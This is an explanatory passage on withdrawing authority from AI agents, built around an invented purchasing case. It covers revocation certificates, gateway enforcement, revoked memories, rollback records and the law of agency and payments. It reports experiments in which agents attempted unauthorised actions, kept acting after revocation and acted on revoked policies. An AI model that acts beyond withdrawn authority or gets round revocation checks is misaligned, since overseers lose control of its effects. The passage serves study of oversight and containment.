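Here *z* is any later sequence of grants, revocations and uses, and *hz* is the history followed by that sequence. A system may treat two histories as the same only if these sets are identical. The sets differ in the export example because "revoke the manager's grant, then export" is valid after only one of the histories.

The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. If a chain of delegations runs from an owner through ten agents, there are 45 possible shortcuts, which are extra delegations from someone in the chain to an agent further down. None of them changes who can reach whom today, since the chain already connects everybody, but each may matter after a revocation. A list of current permissions therefore looks the same in 2⁴⁵ different situations, about 35 trillion. To tell them apart, the company needs to keep only 45 bits.

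The paper also tested whether language models can handle such cases. It used pairs of histories with opposite correct answers and counted a pair only if the model got both right. Four open-weight models given a 256-token summary of events got 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When the researchers added the correct decision from a trusted record, the scores rose to 16, 16, 16 and 15. The increase mostly shows that the models could follow an answer they were given.

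GPT-5.6, which had to work out the answer, got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from summaries. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so no model could have told the histories apart from them. An agent that shortens its own history to save space could lose a grant in the same way.

In another test, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 kept their own notes of up to 1,024 tokens as events arrived. Using these notes, they got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right, respectively. With an exact record, which always fitted in the same space, they got 94 and 88. Some errors came from the notes and others from the reasoning. In the cases with expiring grants, Gemma's notes passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

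It is safer to keep the record outside the model and have ordinary software enforce it. In 128 runs without enforcement, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all eight took effect. In 128 separate runs with a gate that checked every proposal against the record, Qwen's judgement was no better and it again attempted eight, but none took effect.

### Whether anything already sent can still act

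A correct list of surviving grants doesn't stop the midnight payment. In September 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed a procedure for this second problem. It ends with a certificate that a particular original approval, which they call a root, can no longer authorise a new effect at any of the services covered. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. Work under other roots may continue.

The company's ledger first retires approval A. In the same step, it freezes two lists, one of the services that any work done under A could reach and one of the messages that this work has sent. From then on, nobody can issue new authority under A or pass on existing authority.

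The cut takes effect at the bank only when the bank installs a fence, a lasting entry in its own system after which it refuses to authorise anything under A. Suppose the cut comes at 15:00 and the fence at 15:04. An immediate payment that the bank accepted at 15:02 stands, and the bank must issue a receipt showing that the payment came before the fence. A request at 15:05 fails. The bank uses its own log to check whether each request came before or after the fence, so its clock need not agree with the company's.

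Messages in transit can slip past a check of each service. For example, a payment service may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends an instruction, and the bank may report an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that instruction. Both reports are true, but a live instruction was on its way between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique number. If *S* contains the numbers that the senders report, *T* the list frozen at the cut and *R* the numbers with a final outcome, the certificate requires

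$$S = T = R$$

with each number appearing exactly once. A message's final outcome is that a recipient accepted it and now accounts for the resulting work, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

Some work that used approval A may also have independent support. For each piece of work, the system records every minimal set of approvals that would be enough, and the set the work relies on. If either A or B alone would be enough, work under A may move to B. This move, called rebinding, requires a new authorisation decision for exactly the same remaining operation. Without that decision, an agent could keep using A's authority under B's name. If the work needs both A and B, it has to stop. The midnight payment cannot move to approval B, which covers a different supplier.

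A separate verifier then examines the evidence and reaches one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning for approval A |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | The fences are in place, every message has an outcome, and all work under A has ended, has moved to other support, or has a receipt showing that the service accepted it before the fence |
| Not quiescent | The verifier has found something that can still act, or an effect that got past a fence |
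| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |

The company cannot get a positive verdict from missing evidence by waiting longer. If an ordinary bank offers no fence and no reliable account of its schedule, the verdict would be "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang argue that no observer could do better, because two banks could send identical replies while only one still held a live payment.

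Even a bank that takes part might not stop the midnight payment. In this scheme, an effect commits at the last authorisation decision before it happens. If the bank makes that decision at midnight, the fence blocks the payment. But if the bank makes its only decision when it accepts the instruction, the payment committed before the fence, although the bank could still cancel it. The company could then receive a valid certificate in the afternoon and still lose 2,000 euros at midnight. To prevent this, the company should either cancel the payment separately or ask the bank to check authorisation again when the payment falls due, as commit-time authorisation requires.

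The certificate does not guarantee that earlier actions will be undone, so it leaves the deposit, the drawings and the cancelled order unchanged. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as separate work with its own authorisation. An agent asking for the refund therefore needs a new grant, because approval A can no longer authorise anything.

### What 17 tests can show

Zhu and Wang built a version of the procedure that runs on one computer and tested it on 17 cases. In the most useful ones, a separate program had already scheduled an effect when the controller tried to stop it. In both cases that used cancellation alone, the program acknowledged the request but the effect still went through. The effect also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. In both cases with a cut and a fence, the system refused the effect. It also did so after a restart and when a program was working from outdated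 information.

All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance, and a separately written checker confirmed each result. The researchers then altered the recorded evidence in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so the changes would not be obvious. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

The failures are the strongest evidence here, because a single late effect after an acknowledged cancellation proves that an acknowledgement doesn't guarantee a stop. The successes show that the program follows its design in anticipated situations, several of which have only one case each. The tests involved no bank, network or outside service, and the effects were harmless records. Even if the 17 cases had been a random sample of real shutdowns, a system that failed 16 per cent of the time would pass them all about once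 in 20 attempts.

The general claim rests on a proof that, under nine assumptions, the verifier never issues a false certificate. One assumption is that the frozen list of services is complete. If the company left its mail server off that list, the certificate would not cover emails that an agent could still send under approval A.

### What a revocation receipt proves

A company may already receive messages confirming that a revocation has arrived. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, October 2026) tested how well such messages prove that the revocation has taken effect. The paper, which shares two authors with VERA, covers gateways, the programs that let an agent's calls through to its tools, and divides a revocation into six stages.

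| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | A notice is in the queue for sending |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has blocked the old authority and confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period |

The main experiment ran on 16 rented servers. Keycloak, a widely used login system, sent revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers blocked only the connection between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation had reached stage C3. The researchers sent 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database entry if it took effect. All 112 calls assigned to the second receiver's gateways took effect, whereas none of the 225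 did when the connection worked.

The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a second set of servers. The share was about half because the experiment cut off half the gateways, so it does not measure how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows what can happen after a genuine receipt.

A live agent produced less predictable results. It worked on ten tasks, twice under each condition, and the researchers revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, all 31 of its later calls failed. When the notice got stuck at a receiver, all 344 of its later calls went through and caused 145 lasting changes. Liu and colleagues caution that this is not an incident rate either. The agent also completed few of its tasks correctly, so a more capable agent may behave differently.

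Confirmation from every gateway is better evidence than a stored notice, but a gateway may have let calls through before it confirmed. Only one of eight constructed cases was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false positives, and treating C4 as completion gave five. The company therefore still has reason to check the bank account after it receives a message that the sub-agent's access has ended.

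### Revoked facts in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory between tasks. Some memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so that people can later see what the agent believed at the time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested in September 2026 whether such a mark stops the fact from reaching the agent.

They stored a revoked policy and its replacement in five memory systems, asked an ordinary question, and let an agent act on what came back. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. The systems behaved differently:

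- Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, with a mark that an application could read.
- mem0 did the same only after the researchers changed a retrieval setting.
- Zep returned revoked policies but did not show applications the mark.
- langmem and cognee did not return the old policy when the researchers entered the change directly.

When the researchers instead supplied ordinary text that mentioned the change, the systems mem0, langmem and cognee did not record the revocation in any of the nine scenarios, so they could not enforce it.

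With Graphiti and the altered mem0, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement every time, possibly because the old policies used more absolute wording. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only from 43 to 37 per cent, because they saw the text of both policies but not the mark showing which one was outdated. A filter that removed marked facts before the agents read them reduced the rate to zero.

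For stores without a usable mark, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one. This is much harder to get right. On Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked facts. An early version used the order of the search results to guess which fact was newer. With one store, it withheld the current policy and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100 per cent.

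Blocking actions under approval A also leaves the purchasing agent's notes unchanged. If they still list the bank account as the supplier's, the agent could pay the wrong company under a new, valid approval. So the buyer has to withdraw approval A and also correct the false information in every record and memory that came from the registry extract.

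## Tracing a wrong approval to the effects that need repair

Withdrawing approval A and correcting the false bank details prevents further damage, but it does not recover the deposit or restore the cancelled order. To do that, the company needs a list of everything that approval A led to, which it can compile only if its software kept the right records while the agents were working.

*Always-On Agents*, the survey from June 2026, calls its rule for such records rollback traceability. Every action must carry a link to the stored records that justified it. If one of those records later proves bad, the links lead to a limited list of decisions and effects to repair. The software has to save each link when the agent acts, because a bank statement doesn't show which note or approval led to a payment.

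The survey describes each stored item by eight fields. The table shows these fields for a note that the purchasing agent might have saved at 09:00.

| Field | Meaning | Entry for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The content | "This account belongs to the supplier" |
| Authority | What permits the item to influence actions | Approval A |
| Scope | Who may use it, and for what | Payments to this supplier |
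| Mutability | Whether and how it may change | Open to revision |
| Provenance | Its sources and how they were processed | Registry extract |
| Recoverability | The decisions and effects it influenced | Deposit, midnight payment |
| Actionability | Evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment | Evidence |
| Time | Its place in the order of events | 09:00 |

Most memory systems explicitly store only the value, according to the survey. With the value alone, the company could correct the note at 15:00 but would not learn that two payments had relied on it.

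A search that starts from the note finds only the deposit and the midnight payment, while one that starts from approval A finds all of the first five steps. The company should start from the approval, because the manager would not have given it if they had known the true facts. The shorter list from the note is still useful for deciding what to repair first.

### How rare such records are

Only 27 of the survey's 435 works have any rollback mechanism, and none scores a system on undoing a tool's effects after the authority behind them has lapsed. None reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used.

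In such a test, an agent might make a payment under a delegated grant and then, after someone withdraws the grant, encounter a temporary fault that prompts it to retry. It would be wrong either to send the payment again or to restore the agent's earlier state as if the first payment had never happened.

One coder produced the counts by labelling every work with the stages of an agent's memory that it dealt with, from observing and writing to auditing and rollback. A second coder independently labelled 236 of the works, and the two agreed on 82 per cent of the stage labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

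The two coders agreed less often about rollback. At least one of them gave that label to 19 works in the sample, but both gave it to only 11. The count of 27 works on rollback could therefore easily be off by several. This hardly affects the conclusion, since 269 works deal with retrieving memories, and even three times as many works on rollback would be fewer than one in five.

The selection of works matters more when interpreting the figure. Many of the searches targeted rollback, permissions and deletion, so these topics are probably more common in the sample than in the field. But only 14 works in the sample date from before 2023, so the figure reflects little of the decades of research on database recovery.

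### A pilot test of what memory systems keep

The survey also introduces the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, a small test of whether memory systems keep the necessary records. Each case is a series of events. In one, a user saves a billing value, a restart repeats the write, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion.

Each event has an identifier for detecting repeats, a list of any events it replaces or contradicts, and a rating of how far to trust its source. It also has a permission epoch, a number that goes up whenever somebody's authority changes. The memory system receives the events one at a time and then answers neutral questions about the outcome. Fixed code marks the answers rather than a language model.

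The system must meet 15 obligations, such as reporting the current permission epoch after a revocation, refusing a task whose permission is out of date, and logging a rollback after an external action. Another 41 checks test for leaks, such as a deleted address that reappears. The researchers report the two scores separately because a system that remembers nothing would pass every leak check.

| System | Obligations met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
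|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three stores that keep the text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| Store that extracts facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0, a published memory package | 3 | 36 |

Of the three text stores, one retrieves the most recent events, one supplies all of them, and one searches by similarity of meaning. All three met the same seven obligations, mostly ones that a model can meet by reading, such as working out whether somebody had deleted a value. They failed where the answer required a maintained record, such as a permission epoch or a log of rollbacks. The stores that extract facts did worse because they turned each structured event into a short text and lost its other fields.

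The perfect score in the first row shows only that a system can meet all the obligations, because the program that earned it follows the same rules used for marking. The other stores used a small language model of about 7 billion parameters. Three other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better when given every event, but a much stronger model might work out some of the missing answers.

The researchers did not add the missing fields to one of the weaker stores and rerun the test. They acknowledge that this is necessary to show whether the fields alone would close the gap. The pilot covers only nine patterns of events, with a few longer episodes as a further check. It also tests whether a system logs a rollback, not whether the rollback works, so a system could get full marks for the deposit without recovering any of the 6,000 euros.

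### Whether an approval covers its own repair

Once the company has its list, somebody needs authority to act on it. Withdrawing approval A may also have removed the permission needed to cancel the midnight payment.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes to settle this in advance. Its design has one component that decides whether an agent may act and four that enforce the decision on the network, in the identity system, on the machine and in the data. An instruction that causes a lasting effect must come with instructions for compensating for that effect. If a policy clause permits an action under some condition, it also implicitly permits the compensation if that condition later becomes false.

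Whoever writes the policy must also classify each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. A non-compensable action, such as sending an email, needs explicit authorisation. In the purchasing example, the general approval to take on a supplier would not have covered sending the drawings.

Suppose the clause permits payments on condition that the account belongs to the supplier. When the bank check fails at 15:00, the company already has permission to cancel the midnight payment and ask for the deposit back, provided the rule covers conditions that people believed and later found to be false, as well as those that become false. This condition was false from the start. If the clause had required only a registry extract, the condition would still hold at 15:00 and nobody would have permission to compensate.

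Applied literally, the rule can also authorise too much. Suppose the budgeting agent may cancel orders when the budget is below 5,000 euros. If it cancels an order and a refund lifts the budget above that a month later, the condition becomes false and the rule permits the agent to reorder the goods, even if nobody needs them any more. Policies would have to specify whether a condition must be true only when the agent acts or must also remain true afterwards. Anyone who can make a condition look false can also exploit the rule. For example, a forged mismatch notice could authorise cancelling an honest supplier's payment.

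Zhang (2026) takes the opposite position in *Agent libOS*, which describes software that runs agents and controls their access to files, services and other resources. Restoring an agent's saved state in this software does not undo the agent's outside effects. Zhang has not built a compensation function, but writes that any future one would have to be a new protected operation with its own authority, a check on where its data goes, and its own effect and audit records. This requirement fits the rest of the design, in which records explain past actions but never grant permission. For example, a log entry showing that approval A covered the deposit would not authorise an agent to seek a refund.

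Separate authorisation suits most repairs in the purchasing example, because they are new actions with their own risks. A refund request reveals details of the deal to another company, and ordering the goods again spends money. But waiting for authorisation delays the repair. If the bank check had failed at 23:50, the company might not have found anybody before midnight to authorise cancelling the payment.

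The company could avoid that delay by granting a few powers beforehand, limited to actions that stop or hold something. For example, the treasurer could have a standing power to cancel pending payments and block supplier records. This power must not depend on approval A, and the software should still check and record each use. Repairs that spend money, disclose information or delete records should wait for a separate decision. Tallam and Zhang report no tests of compensation, so only reasoning supports this division.

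### Approval A, from the freeze to the final report

The following procedure is a synthesis for the invented purchasing case. It combines parts of several published designs, none of which covers the whole.

At 15:00 the company freezes approval A. It withdraws the manager's grant and the sub-agent's share of it, tells every service it can reach to refuse further work under A, and blocks payments to the supplier record. Approval B stays in force. The company also suspends the budgeting agent's power to cancel orders, because the deposit has reduced the budget and the agent might cancel another. It then copies the logs before correcting or restoring anything.

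Next, the company lists the effects. It starts with every action whose record names approval A, then adds any action that read something those actions wrote, and repeats this until the list stops growing:

$$F_0=\{e : A \text{ justified } e\}$$

$$F_{i+1}=F_i\cup\{e : e \text{ read something that an action in } F_i \text{ wrote}\}$$

The first list contains steps 1 to 5. Following the reads of the reduced balance adds step 7 and perhaps step 6.

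The company therefore asks whether each added action would have happened without the deposit. The 900 euro payment would have gone ahead anyway, and approval B covers it, so the company takes step 6 off the list. The cancelled order stays on the list unless trial runs on a copy of the accounts suggest the agent would have cancelled it anyway. The company should record why it removed each action in case it later finds a fault in approval B.

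It then sorts the remaining effects by what it can still do about them.

| Item | State | Repair | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 2,000 euros | Pending until midnight | Cancel it with the bank | Treasurer, under the standing power |
| Sub-agent's 8,000 euros | Reversible | Withdrawn in the freeze | Manager who gave approval A |
| Supplier record | Reversible | Keep it, but block payments | Treasurer, under the standing power |
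| Deposit of 6,000 euros | Compensable, if the recipient agrees | Ask for a refund | Finance director |
| Cancelled order | Compensable, if the goods remain | Order again | Head of the department that needs them |
| Drawings | Final | Ask the recipient to delete them | Finance director, after legal advice |

An item's state can change over time. If the company does nothing, the midnight payment becomes a second deposit, and the company has to ask for 8,000 euros back. A label assigned when the policy was written would not show this, so the list also needs deadlines.

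Repairs should follow the order of those deadlines. The company cancels the midnight payment first, then contacts the bank about the deposit, because the recipient may spend the money. It asks the seller to hold the cancelled goods while the company decides whether to buy them, since another customer could take them at any time. That afternoon, it should also ask for the drawings to be deleted. Closing the supplier record can wait until the company has booked any refund against it.

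The refund and the new order affect the same budget. Until the 6,000 euros arrives, the accounts should show it as a requested refund, not as available money. If somebody adds it back to the budget before then, the budgeting agent may release orders that the company cannot pay for. Ordering the cancelled goods before the refund arrives may therefore require a temporary budget increase, which is another decision for a person.

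Each repair needs its own grant, with an exact action, a limit and an expiry time. The grant to reorder might allow one purchase from the original seller at up to 5 per cent above the old price. The software should record which effect each repair is meant to correct, so that the company can trace the repairs if one proves wrong. A different agent should carry out the repairs, because the purchasing agent's memory still contains the false bank details.

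A repair can also have an unknown outcome, as a payment can when the bank's reply is lost. According to Zhang, Agent libOS does not automatically repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. A repair agent that followed the same rule would ask the seller whether the new order had arrived.

The company then corrects the purchasing agent's memory and plans. It replaces the false note with a statement that the account belongs to another company, that the agent has paid 6,000 euros and that a refund is outstanding. It withdraws any summaries that repeat the old fact and checks new ones before the agent uses them. It also removes planned actions, such as paying the balance on delivery.

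Restoring the agent's memory to its state at 08:59 would be riskier. The agent would lose the false note but also forget the deposit. *Always-On Agents* describes a related hazard, in which an agent restarts from a saved state and words its request slightly differently. The outside service treats the request as new, so the agent may pay twice or reuse a permission that it had already used up. When an agent starts as a copy of a saved state, Zhang avoids part of this problem by removing pending model actions and any grants revoked since the save.

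Finally, the company reports what has been repaired and what remains. On the first evening, an accurate report would list the midnight payment as cancelled if the bank has confirmed the cancellation, the refund as requested, the order as on hold and the drawings as impossible to recall. It would also list any gaps in the records. Each open item needs a person responsible for it and a date for the next check.

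### When records are missing

Suppose the company has lost an hour of the agents' logs. Tallam proposes using the surviving records to calculate an upper bound, a set of possible actions that is certain to include everything the agents did. Each record identifies its neighbours in the chain, so an investigator can see which ones are missing. The investigator has to treat a missing record as unknown, never as proof that nothing happened.

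Tallam tested this on 1,000 synthetic workflows, and the bound included every real action each time. By Tallam's definition, the bound should shrink as more records become available, but Tallam reports that it never did. A bound can include every real action simply by including every conceivable one, so the practical value of Tallam's bound is unclear.

Spending limits give the purchasing company a more useful bound on the payments that missing records could hide. The sub-agent could commit 8,000 euros under approval A, and the surviving records account for all of it. If the missing hour is from the sub-agent's log, the sub-agent cannot have made further payments under A, as long as the services enforced the limit. The purchasing agent had 12,000 euros left, so a gap in its log could hide payments up to that amount. The bank statement can show whether it made any. Emails have no such limit,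 so the company would need the mail server's records to learn whether the agent sent the drawings to anyone else.

Somebody may also have deleted records deliberately. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so removing a record breaks the chain. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record, Tallam's chain revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the chain, where no later record could show the break. Adding a separate attestation of the newest record exposed every deletion. The end of the chain matters at 15:00 because the latest records show what the agents did just before the company found the error.

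### Influence through a model's context

A database can record that the budgeting agent read a balance, but it is harder to trace how a paragraph of text affected a language model's decision. Suppose the purchasing agent writes in a shared weekly summary that the company has found a cheaper source of pumps, and a planning agent reads this and stops negotiating with the old supplier. The planning agent's decision depends on the purchasing agent's, even though no payment or grant connects them.

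Agent libOS keeps a list of the stored items considered for each call to the model. According to Zhang, the list shows whether the software included each item, why, and whether it used the full text or a shortened version. The company could find the planning agent's decision by searching these lists for every call that included the registry extract, the false note or the weekly summary.

The search would also find calls in which the text made no difference. Agent libOS keeps the labels of everything in a model's context, even if the model appears to have ignored some of it. This is the right choice for preventing leaks, but it makes repair lists long. If the registry extract stayed in the purchasing agent's context all day, every later decision the agent made that day would be on the list.

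Because a language model's answers vary, trial runs without the suspect text are better for deciding which items to examine first than for ruling items out. If a decision is expensive or irreversible, a person should recheck the evidence even if the trial runs give the same result.

Neither method works well if a summary has lost the record of its sources. *Always-On Agents* notes that tracing derived memories requires a record of what each one came from, and that condensing memories often destroys that record. If the weekly summary does not identify the purchasing agent's note as a source, a search for that note stops at the summary. Saving the sources with every summary takes little work compared with reading a week of text to find them.

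### Later changes and new harm

While the company compiles its list, other people keep working with the same records. By 16:00, somebody may have corrected the supplier's address, and another manager may have found the right bank account and approved a sound order. Restoring the supplier record to an earlier version would erase both changes. The repair should change only the false bank details, if they are still there.

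Tallam adopts a standard database method that stops a repair to a record if its version has changed since the repair was prepared. Tallam acknowledges that conflicts between agents' actions are harder to detect than conflicts within a database, because the actions affect many different systems.

Suppose an employee notices at 15:30 that the goods from the cancelled order are missing and orders them by telephone. The telephone order does not change the cancelled order's record, so a version check passes and the repair agent buys the goods a second time. Before reordering, the agent should also check whether the company still needs the goods, which may mean asking the department that ordered them.

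Repairs can also disclose too much information. A refund request needs to identify the payment, but it should not include the drawings or the full correspondence with the supplier. The data check that Zhang requires for a compensation would help here, because an agent allowed to request a refund might otherwise attach everything it has on file.

The bank check may be misleading, because the account might belong to the supplier's parent company, which collects payments for the whole group. In that case, holding the midnight payment for a day would do little harm, but accusing the supplier of fraud or cancelling the whole contract could do lasting damage. The company should first make the repairs that are easy to reverse and call the supplier on a number that did not come from the registry extract or the supplier's emails.

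## What other people may keep and what cannot be taken back

When the company calls the supplier after the bank check, the supplier may already have read the drawings and started on the parts. Withdrawing approval A changes what the company's own software accepts. But whether the supplier can still hold the company to a deal depends, in law, largely on what the supplier could reasonably believe. The rules below are mainly those of common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, and their details vary by country.

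### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

In law, an agent is a person who can create legal relations between another person (the principal) and third parties. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority. Actual authority comes from the principal's consent, which may be express or implied, for example by the job the agent holds. Apparent authority, which they call ostensible, comes from the principal's words or conduct. These must suggest to the third party that the agent has authority, and the third party must reasonably rely on that.

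Revoking an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, a man had let a trader treat his wife as his agent. Her actual authority ended when he became insane, but he still had to pay for what she then bought because the trader did not know about his insanity.

Suppose the manager had told the supplier in the morning that the purchasing agent could order up to 20,000 euros' worth of parts. The company withdraws approval A at 15:00. At 15:10 an order for 3,000 euros goes out from a queue that nobody had found, and the supplier accepts it. If the supplier has not heard of the withdrawal and has no reason to suspect a problem, the company will probably have to honour the order, even though its log correctly lists the order as unauthorised.

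The freeze at 15:00 should therefore include a message to everyone who has reason to think the agent acts for the company. A neutral message is enough, such as "Our purchasing agent can no longer place orders."

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a person, but this has not helped companies escape responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity. Blycha and colleagues apply the rule on apparent authority to AI agents, but they leave open whether a credential can count as the principal's statement that the agent has authority. If it can, a token that still shows a limit of 8,000 euros after 15:00 could commit the company to that amount.

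They also point out that ordinary notice is too slow for an agent that deals with many businesses within seconds. In their design, the company would send each revocation to software at the other businesses, which would then refuse the agent's requests. A contract could make the recorded revocation count as notice. If the message did not arrive, the credential's expiry time would limit the exposure. For outsiders with no such contract, the effect of a public record of the revocation would depend on legislation. Simulations of the design were still running when the paper appeared, so its benefits are unproven. A company can already use the contract term on its own by agreeing with its regular suppliers that a message to a named address ends an agent's authority.

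### Approving an act afterwards

Sometimes the company will want to keep what an agent did without authority. Ratification is a principal's decision to adopt such an act afterwards, and the law then generally treats the act as authorised from the start. The principal must know the important facts and adopt the whole transaction, so the company could not accept a seller's discount and reject the deposit that came with it. Ratification usually comes too late if the other side has already withdrawn.

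Suppose the order at 15:10 had gone to a seller that had never dealt with the company and had no grounds for relying on the agent. The company could refuse the order, or ratify it at 16:30 because it needs the parts. If it ratifies the order, the log should record a new decision at 16:30 and leave the 15:10 entry unchanged. Otherwise, an investigator would conclude that the controls had worked.

A company can also ratify an order by its conduct, for example by using the delivered parts when it knows that nobody authorised the order. If software accepts deliveries and pays invoices automatically, the seller could argue that the company had ratified the order, and the company would have to show that nobody there knew enough to ratify it. The company could avoid this argument by holding any deliveries and invoices linked to a frozen approval.

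Approval A itself needs no ratification, because the manager had the power to give it.

### Void contracts and contracts that stand until somebody sets them aside

Approval A was wrong from the start, but the contract with the supplier may still be valid. A void contract never had any legal effect, while a voidable one is valid until the party with the right to set it aside does so. That party can lose the right by confirming the deal or waiting too long. Whether the contract is void or voidable depends largely on why the bank details were false.

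| What the company discovers | Likely position of the contract |
|---|---|
| The registry made an error and the supplier is honest | Valid, with bank details to correct |
| The supplier lied about the account to get the deal | Voidable |
| Somebody impersonated the supplier | Void or voidable, depending on whom the company meant to deal with |
| The agent had neither actual nor apparent authority | Does not bind the company unless it ratifies |

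The distinction between void and voidable contracts matters most to people further along the chain. Suppose the company had also lent the supplier some tools, then sold them to the supplier under the contract, and the supplier resold them to a workshop at noon. If the contract was void, the company can usually reclaim the tools from the workshop. If it was voidable, the workshop can usually keep them, provided it bought them in good faith before the company set the contract aside.

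Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, revoking a grant leaves the permission tables as if the grant had never been made. The law treats a void contract similarly. The rule suits permissions because the company controls the tables, but applying it to the tools would often take property from a buyer who had done nothing wrong.

### Mistakes that involve automated systems

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, is the main American law on electronic contracts. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 10 deals with errors, and the Arizona Legislature enacted its version as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

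Under the section, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's automated system, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, can undo its effect if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. On discovering the error, they must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return what they received, and they must not have benefited from it. A confirmation screen normally removes this right because it gives the person a chance to catch the error.

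This would not help the purchasing company, since the right belongs only to human beings who make mistakes. Under the Act's official commentary, errors by the automated system itself are covered by the ordinary law of mistake, or by a checking procedure the parties have agreed on. If one party followed that procedure and the other did not, the party that followed it can undo the effect of an error the procedure would have revealed. But the section covers only errors in messages between the parties, and the false information at 09:00 came from a registry.

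The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, deals more directly with software that acts unpredictably. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published it with a guide for legislators. The Model Law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action to a person. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The article covers only attribution and leaves liability and the law of agency to other rules.

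Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits what the other party can rely on. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the user of the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

For example, a workshop's agent might order 6,000 pumps when the workshop always buys six. A seller that knew the workshop's needs probably could not enforce the order. A new seller might be able to, because it would have less reason to notice the mistake.

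Neither condition clearly holds for the deposit. The company expected its sub-agent to pay 6,000 euros but was mistaken about who owned the account. It would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or misrepresentation.

The cancelled order is even harder to recover. The budgeting agent acted within its own authority, and the seller could not have known that the agent had read a misleading balance. If the contract allowed cancellation, the seller can sell the goods to somebody else, and the company can only ask to buy them again. If it did not, the cancellation message was probably a breach of contract. The company may be able to withdraw the message before the seller accepts it or acts on it, so the company should contact the seller that afternoon.

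A party may be unable to undo a transaction by itself, even when a fault caused it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed them the next day, and the court held that this broke its contract with the trader who had profited. The majority asked whether the programmer who wrote the trader's software had known of a mistake. Blycha and colleagues recall the dissenting view that attributing a programmer's intention to software at the moment it acts is a legal fiction. That fiction is even less convincing for a general-purpose language model, whose developers had no view about the price in a particular transaction.

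Agreeing on reversals beforehand is safer. UNCITRAL gives the example of trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions, and article 8 leaves such agreements in place. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of terms for this kind of trade, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version. The company's own terms could give both sides a day to cancel any order an agent placed under an approval that later proved wrong. Suppliers would probably ask for a higher price or wait a day before starting work.

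### When a payment can come back

How easily a payer can get money back depends on the method of payment and how far the payment has gone.

A card payment usually begins with an authorisation, which reserves money without moving it. The seller can release the money at that stage or refund the payment later. If the seller refuses, the payer's bank may be able to reverse the payment through a chargeback, for example when the goods never arrived or a thief used the card. Chargebacks have deadlines, and the seller can contest them. A purchase by the company's own agent does not count as theft just because the manager relied on a false document.

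A bank transfer offers less protection. The payer can normally cancel a scheduled transfer until the bank's cut-off time, which may be well before the payment goes out. The treasurer should therefore ask at 15:00 when the cut-off for the midnight payment is, since it could be the end of the working day. Once the bank has sent a transfer, it can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient usually has to agree unless there has been fraud or a bank error. Instant transfers leave almost no time to cancel.

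A payment is settled once the banks have discharged what they owe each other for it. Payment systems make settlement final so that a bank can safely pass the money on. The system then cannot unwind the payment, but the payer may still have a legal claim against the recipient.

The company may have a claim for the deposit against the business that owns the account, because people generally have to return money paid to them by mistake. That business could have a defence if it spent the money in good faith before hearing of the mistake, or if the supplier owed it money and it accepted the deposit as repayment.

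The company may also still owe the supplier 6,000 euros. If the supplier chose the account, paying into it probably counts as paying the supplier. If a fraudster substituted the account number, the company may have to pay again, even if it has not yet recovered the first payment. It should find out where the number came from before it demands a refund from anyone.
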